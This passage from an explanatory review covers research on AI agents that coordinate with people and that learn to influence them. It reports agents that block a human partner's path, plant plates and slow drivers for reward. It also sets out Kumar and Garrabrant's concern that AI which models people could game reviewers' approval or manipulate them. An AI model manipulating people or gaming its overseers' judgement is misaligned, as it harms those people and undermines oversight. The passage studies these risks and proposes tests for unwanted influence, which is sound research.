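*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, the agent that beat GAMMA in the trial with 119 people. TALENTS works out its partner's style during the game and adapts to it. Like GAMMA, which generates artificial partners, it learns to summarise how artificial agents play, but it also sorts the summaries into a few styles. It then trains with generated partners of each style and is told which style each one has.

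With a new partner, it has to find the style for itself. Each style c predicts the partner's next action with some probability p_c, and the agent updates the style's weight in two steps:

w_c ← w_c · p_c^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1,

w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c + α/K.

The first step gives more weight to styles that predicted well, and η sets how much more. The second gives each of the K styles a small share of the total weight, so none disappears. The AI then plays the response it learned for the style with the most weight.

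The second step matters when people switch styles. Suppose there are two styles, and the first has predicted a person's moves three times better than the second for 100 moves. If the person switches and the second style now predicts three times better, it would need more than 100 moves to take the lead under the first step alone (with η = 1). With α = 0.02, the second style's weight never falls below 1%, and it takes the lead after four moves. In tests where a different software partner took over halfway through the game, TALENTS without the second step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

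The table shows average scores with 12 unfamiliar software partners. All three agents in the table learned from a pool of agents that had their own preferences.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |

In Forced Coordination, the plain best response did better than TALENTS. Neither cook can score alone there, and TALENTS trained with many ineffective partners, so it earned too little reward to learn well.

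In the trial with people, TALENTS was rated higher for fluency and trust, but the difference was significant only against the best-response agent. TALENTS needed no human records, but it can recognise only styles that resemble those in its training data. It also treats changes in a partner's style as unrelated to its own behaviour, even when its behaviour caused them.

### AI that changes what people do

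An AI that predicts how its actions will affect people can choose actions to steer them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in the game Overcooked. Their AI learned entirely from recordings of people playing together. The researchers then changed the reward, for example by doubling it when the human delivered the soup, to test whether the AI could influence a partner who was playing normally.

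The AI learned to put a plate beside its partner and walk away. In one game, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, but some players had put plates down and others had picked up plates that happened to be near them. The AI combined the two behaviours. In another task, where tomato soup was worth double, a second version of the AI blocked the way to the onions until the person headed for the tomatoes.

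Ten people took part, and these AIs scored higher than clones of human players. Hong and colleagues also paired the onion-blocking AI and the AIs it was compared with with a program that always fetched onions. They all scored about the same, which is good evidence that the advantage came from changing the partner's behaviour. The researchers also point out that scores were higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the pots start empty and any team needs time to serve its first soup.

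Since at least 2016, driving researchers have built planners that let a car influence nearby human drivers. The planner predicts the driver's best response to each manoeuvre the car could make, then picks the manoeuvre whose predicted response best serves the car's goal. For instance, the car may start to merge because the planner predicts that the driver will brake. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested how long this influence lasts. They rewarded a simulated car for slowing people down and had each person encounter it 36 times, at junctions, on a highway and at roundabouts.

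At first people often yielded. By the end, the 45 online participants passed the car significantly more often, and the 10 who drove with a steering wheel got significantly further. The drivers had practised beforehand until they reached expert scores, so their improvement probably came from learning about the car rather than learning to drive. The planner failed because it assumed people would always react the same way.

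Sagheb and colleagues then designed a planner that also estimates how the driver's strategy changes in response to the car. In trials with 20 drivers, and with 11 people who interacted with a drone, this more realistic human model helped the planner keep influencing people for more than 25 encounters, better than earlier methods did.

An AI can also learn about people by influencing them. A driver stuck behind a slow car looks like one who wants to go slowly. The autonomous car in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) therefore acts in ways that reveal how fast the other driver wants to go, then encourages drivers who prefer to go fast to change lanes. In simulation, this raised the other vehicle's speed by 20%.

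The same ability can help or harm the person. A car that encourages a fast driver to overtake may benefit both. But the car in the 36 encounters worked against the driver, much as the team-chess agents led weak opponents into errors. Even in a cooperative game, the AI may be wrong about what the person wants. Hong and colleagues warn that influence towards the wrong objective can leave people worse off, as when recommender systems waste people's time.

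### Should AI model people at all?

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that does not model people. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They used "human model" to include models of what people want or approve of.

Their first argument is that modelling humans makes an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI draws up plans for a city's transport system and people review them. Half of the plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of approved plans are good. If the AI also has a model of what reviewers like, it may produce bad plans that 60% of reviewers would approve, and then only 60% of approved plans are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies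 past tests instead of the subject.

The second argument is that mistakes in building an AI could do more harm if it models people. A small error can turn an AI that understands people well into one that manipulates them, because it already knows what they overlook. If it also represents what people value, an error that reversed its goal could do more harm than the same error in an AI that only solves puzzles. Other people could also threaten what the AI values in order to control it. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a model of human goals might develop goals of its own. They think human modelling increases the second of these risks only slightly.

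*Thoughts on Human Models* does not treat these arguments as decisive. It concedes that it is hard to specify a useful task without modelling the people it is for, and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designers. It concludes that developers should either model people very well or not at all.

Rohin Shah, who worked on the 2019 Overcooked study, gave three reasons to study collaboration, though he admitted he came up with them after doing the research. First, an AI that helps someone reach a goal only that person knows must coordinate with them as well as learn the goal. Second, AI will probably have to work with agents unlike itself, whatever methods its developers use. Third, and most convincing to him, researchers who try to build useful AI will run into problems sooner and then fix them.

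In a conversation with Garrabrant in 2021, Shah agreed that modelling people brings an AI closer to manipulating them. He favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. But he doubted that developers could get far with AI that hardly models people. He also thought human oversight could make AI much safer, even though an AI learns about people from being overseen. Garrabrant was more pessimistic and doubted that overseers could distinguish an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them.

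The experiments support the concern about manipulation to some extent. Hong and colleagues' AI found the plate trick by using knowledge of how people behave to pursue a reward. The researchers had not told it to steer anyone or shown it examples of successful steering. The driving results are also worrying, because people found it harder to escape the influence of an AI with a better model of human behaviour than one with a crude model.

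But an AI without a human model can influence people too. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents kept bumping into people in Coordination Ring until they gave way. Training an AI without records of human behaviour makes its influence clumsier but doesn't remove it. It is also hard to keep knowledge of people out of today's most capable AI. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves noted that AI trained on human text is more likely to develop human models, and language models learn from enormous amounts of it. Their proposal is more practical for specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

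The argument about checking already applies to collaboration research. An AI that trains with one clone and is tested with a similar one has practised on something close to the test. Results that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as the number of soups served or whether code runs, are harder to improve by pleasing a reviewer, but an AI can still improve them by pushing people around.

Shah's prediction that working on collaboration would expose problems has held up fairly well. Later researchers found that AIs trained with clones of people learn wrong things about how people behave, that AIs score too well when tested with proxies similar to them, and that an AI's influence on people fades as they adapt. Games lasting a few minutes can't show whether fixing such problems makes powerful AI safer.

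Researchers could test for unwanted influence more often. Pairing an AI with a partner it cannot influence, as Hong and colleagues did, shows how much of the AI's advantage comes from changing what its partner does. To learn whether people welcome this change in their behaviour, researchers would have to tell them about it afterwards and ask.
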